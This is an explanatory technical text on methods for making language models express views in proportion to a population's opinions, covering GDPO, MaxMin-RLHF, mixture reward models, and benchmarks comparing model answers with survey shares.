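Win rates alone usually can't show how many people rank each response first, but surveys record people's answers directly. If developers know what share of a group holds each view, they can train a model to express the views in those shares. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called *group distributional preference optimisation* (GDPO).

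### Drawing a belief before writing the response

Yao and colleagues define a *belief* as the degree to which a person agrees with a stance. For a question about a government's record, the beliefs might run from "very good job" to "very bad job". The model first draws a belief b for the prompt x, then writes a response y that expresses it:

π(y|x) = Σ π(b|x) · π(y|b,x),

where the sum runs over a fixed list of beliefs. The target share p*(b|x) is the number of people in the group who hold belief b divided by the total. Developers can also set the shares by hand.

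The loss has one part for each factor. The first part calibrates the beliefs:

KL(π(b|x), p*) − log π(b|x).

The KL term is lowest when the model draws each belief at its target share. The second term, averaged over the people in the data, is also lowest then, because it is the same cross-entropy that recovers first-choice shares when people pick their favourite response. In practice, each belief has its own special token, and the KL term applies to that token's probability.

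The second part is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

−log σ(β log(π(y_c|x,b) / π_ref(y_c|x,b)) − β log(π(y_r|x,b) / π_ref(y_r|x,b))).

Here y_c is a response that expresses b, and y_r expresses a different belief. In Population 1, ordinary DPO trains on conflicting comparisons, 60% favouring A and 40% favouring B. Under GDPO, every comparison favours the response that matches the belief it comes with. The loss then pushes the probability of that response towards 100%, which would eliminate the minority response in ordinary DPO but here only makes the response fit the belief. GDPO's target in Population 1 is therefore 60-40 with any reference model and any β.

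If each person's belief is their favourite response, GDPO's target for any population is the share of people who favour each response. This is group preference matching with each person as a separate group. Paraphrases don't distort this target, but whoever writes the list of beliefs has to decide which answers count as the same.

### The GDPO experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each question as small talk and write replies expressing each possible answer, then trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

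They measured the error with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is the square root of the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. With natural logarithms, a policy that gives A 69% of the time in Population 1 is 0.07 from the 60-40 target, and one that gives A 98% of the time is 0.36 from it.

| Model and country | Examples in the prompt, no training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
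|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, US | 0.513 | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.523 | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, US | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.480 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.499 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

GPT-4o, with five examples in the prompt, scored between 0.53 and 0.55. But it ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time, so the scores are weak evidence of how varied its answers could be.

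Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to conflicting comparisons cancelling out, but the formula for the DPO optimum gives a more exact explanation. For each comparison, they drew the preferred belief from the survey shares and the rejected one at random from the rest. Belief i therefore beats belief j in the ratio p*_i : p*_j, which makes the comparisons BT-embeddable, with the survey shares as the matching distribution. DPO at β = 0.1 then raises these odds to the tenth power. In one question about the European Union's climate policy, 56% answered "somewhat good job" and 24% "somewhat bad job". Even if the reference model matched the survey shares exactly, the DPO optimum would give the 56% answer more than 99.9% of the time.

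In principle, then, preference matching RLHF could have recovered the same shares from the same comparisons without belief labels. Yao and colleagues did not include it as a baseline, so their results show that GDPO avoids DPO's collapse, but not that it needs the labels to do so. The labels should matter more for real populations, whose comparisons rarely fit the BT formula.

Training on the calibration part of the loss alone greatly reduced the distance, while training on the preference part alone did not. The model also learns the shares in supervised fine-tuning, but each example contains only one person's belief, whereas the KL term supplies all the shares for a question at once.

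A more serious limitation is that the distance measures the beliefs the model draws, not the text people read. As judged by GPT-4o, responses expressed the belief that came before them in 47 to 63% of cases under GDPO, compared with 35 to 47% under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. So the views readers see could be in quite different proportions from the beliefs drawn. To show that GDPO represents minorities, Yao and colleagues also print a response that calls the EU's policies a complete failure, a view 8% of respondents held. A proportional model should produce that view 8% of the time, and a single sample can't show whether GDPO does.

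A second test used Amazon reviews of 692 films, with the star rating as the belief and the review as the response. GDPO again came closest to the target shares with both models. At least one one-star review in the data is a complaint about a faulty disc, so the target shares don't purely reflect opinions of the films.

### Finding groups with a mixture of reward models

Developers without a list of beliefs can look for groups in the comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit several reward models at once:

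1. Start with one reward model for each of K groups.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts all of their recorded choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

This is a form of *expectation–maximisation*, a standard algorithm for finding hidden groups. It needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but not demographic labels.

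The people are now divided into groups, each with its own set of scores, and group preference matching starts from these groups. If developers train one policy per group and sample the policies in proportion to group size, the output for Population 1 splits 60-40.

The algorithm can also be used to choose between divisions by comparing how well they fit people's choices. Population 3 can be split into two groups in two ways, and the group preference matching target gives B 40% under the first split and 10% under the second. By direct calculation, the second split predicts people's choices far better, with an average loss of 0.26 per person against 1.87, so choosing the best fit gives a target of 45% A, 10% B and 45% C. The target still depends on the number of groups. In the population with two phrasings of A, B gets 25% with one group and 40% with the best division into two. Adding groups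 never worsens the best possible fit, so developers need another criterion for deciding how many to use.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm with GPT-4 simulating 60 users, split evenly between two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed every user in the right group. This was an easy case, because they gave the algorithm the number of groups in advance.

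They also found that when the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the second's 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues use their reward models for a different purpose from group preference matching. MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that achieves

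max over π of min over groups u of E[r_u(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is the reward model of group u. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise it. They take this goal from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member.

Suppose each person in Population 1 gets a reward of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other. If the policy gives A with probability a, the two groups' expected rewards are a and 1 − a. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the lower of these, so its policy is 50-50 whatever the sizes of the groups, as are Khalaf and colleagues' robust lotteries. A reference model that gives A 80% of the time doesn't change the MaxMin-RLHF policy for any β below 0.72, so the method can remove the reference model's bias.

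In Population 3, the result depends on how much people value their second choice. In the table, each of the three blocs is a group, a first choice has a reward of 1, and a last choice has a reward of 0. The calculations leave out the KL penalty.

| Method | Population 1 (A/B) | Population 3 (A/B/C) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, with favourite responses as beliefs | 60/40 | 45/10/45 |
| One policy per reward model, sampled by group size | 60/40 | 45/10/45 |
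| MaxMin-RLHF, second choice worth 0.6 | 50/50 | 0/100/0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, second choice worth 0.4 | 50/50 | one third each |

MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare rewards between groups, which comparisons within a group don't make possible. If B's supporters in Population 1 have scores of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, their win rates stay the same, but they never count as worse off than A's supporters, so the policy always answers A. Developers have to choose a common zero and scale, and their choice can determine the policy.

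Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method by showing that training on a single reward leaves each distinctive group short of its own best policy, by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller. They call this an impossibility result. But any shared policy must disappoint some group if the groups want different things, so the result is not a reason to prefer the egalitarian goal to a proportional one.

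In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of simulated people wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF with GPT-2 produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' wishes are compatible, unlike those in Population 1.

In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 used each group's preferences to choose between the trained model's answer and the original model's. For one pair of groups, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time with one group and 60.0% with the other. A model trained with a single reward model won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when one was ten times as large. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because MaxMin-RLHF was also trained on evenly split users. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has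 a standard error of about 7 points. *MPO* (2025) argues that fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing their objectives makes training unstable, and it proposes an alternative that needs less compute.

### Comparing a model with the public

To check whether a model matches a population, researchers need questions for which they know the public's answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a test built from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each poll has about 100 multiple-choice questions and typically thousands of respondents. The team weighted the responses and calculated the share of people who chose each answer, both for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. A model's distribution comes from the probabilities it gives to the answer letters.

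A common measure of the difference is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In Population 1, always answering A is 0.4 away from the 60-40 target, and an even split is 0.1 away. The *Wasserstein distance* also accounts for the order of the answers, so confusing "very good" with "somewhat good" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "very bad".

Both measures can give a flat distribution a good score even when the model knows little about the group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct to state the share of people who would choose each answer in the World Values Survey, and compared its figures with the real shares in 66 countries and regions. Mongolia had the second-closest match, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. The match was close because Mongolians' answers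 were spread almost evenly.

Scoring a model on how well it predicts individuals has the opposite bias, because a model that always gives the most popular answer is right more often than one that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 got 47% of answers right on one survey but had an F1 score of only 7%. A gap this large suggests that it rarely got the less common answers right.

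### Drawn answers and stated shares

Researchers can also ask a model to write out the shares, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%". *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with using the model's probabilities for the answer letters and with asking for 30 simulated answers in a row. The table shows the average total variation from the real shares across two public opinion surveys and a new data set about the books people would read.

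| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| 30 simulated answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated shares | 0.229 | 0.244 |

An even split scored 0.363, so the letter probabilities were worse than assuming every answer was equally popular. Some of the error in the simulated answers is unavoidable, since 30 draws from the true shares would be off by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues also ran a simpler test, and the letter probabilities were badly wrong even when they told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip.

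Later work also finds the gap in newer models and in free-text answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (*Emulate or Estimate?*, 2026) had models answer 59 Pew questions about economics as if in an interview, then used a language model to sort the replies into the survey's options. They tested each model before and after post-training. The table again gives total variation, where an even split scores 0.271.

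| Model | Drawn answers, before | Drawn answers, after | Stated shares, before | Stated shares, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the drawn answers much worse but usually improved the stated shares. Claude Opus 4.6 stated the shares most accurately, at 0.142, but Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test its drawn answers. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences between demographic groups to roughly twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. Post-training involves more than RLHF, so the results don't show which step caused these changes.

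Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that the two methods often disagree even about the most popular answer. When they asked three models to answer as people from a given country, the answer with the largest stated share differed from the model's most likely answer on 37% of World Values Survey questions. They also measured how evenly answers were spread for six models on three other data sets, using a scale from 0 for a single answer to 1 for an even split. People's answers scored 0.75, stated shares 0.85 and letter probabilities 0.32.

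They propose a weighted average of the two distributions. The average agrees with the model's most likely answer 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the stated shares alone, but its total variation from the public is higher (0.34 instead of 0.29). Using the average only changes how researchers describe the model. A person who asks the model a question still gets an answer drawn from the original probabilities.

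For this reason, a benchmark that uses stated shares can't show whether a model's output is proportional. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated shares because letter probabilities are too concentrated, but that concentration is what preference matching aims to prevent.

The shares a model states could still help produce proportional output. Meister and colleagues mention feeding them into an external random sampler. A developer could ask the model for the shares, draw one view at random using the shares as probabilities, and have the model write a response that expresses it. This follows the same two steps as GDPO without training. However, errors in the stated shares would carry over to the output.

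### What group-based training requires

GDPO needs a list of beliefs for each prompt and an estimate of how many people hold each one. Unlike surveys, most preference data sets provide neither. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs with a language model, and used GPT-4o and GPT-4 to extract 23 statements from 300 examples in a public data set. In one example, someone asks how to rob a casino, and the rejected response suggests writing a Python script. Yao and colleagues label that response as disagreement with a rule against promoting illegal activity. But an annotator could easily have rejected it just because it made no sense, so counts of inferred beliefs may not describe anyone's opinions.

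Developers also have to decide which population a model should represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't reflect society's preferences. Survey researchers can correct for this with demographic weights, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does for public opinion in Asia, but developers still have to choose the population. If one country splits 60-40 between A and B and another of equal size splits 20-80, the combined target is 40-60, which matches neither. GDPO avoids the problem by training a separate model for each group, but developers then need to know which group each user belongs to.

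Small groups provide little data. A group that makes up 1% of a 3,000-person poll has 30 members, so an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of about 9 points. In a proportional policy for the whole population, an error of that size moves the result by less than 0.1 points, because the group has only 1% of the weight. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the same group can determine the entire policy if it is the worst off, so errors in its reward model affect everyone.
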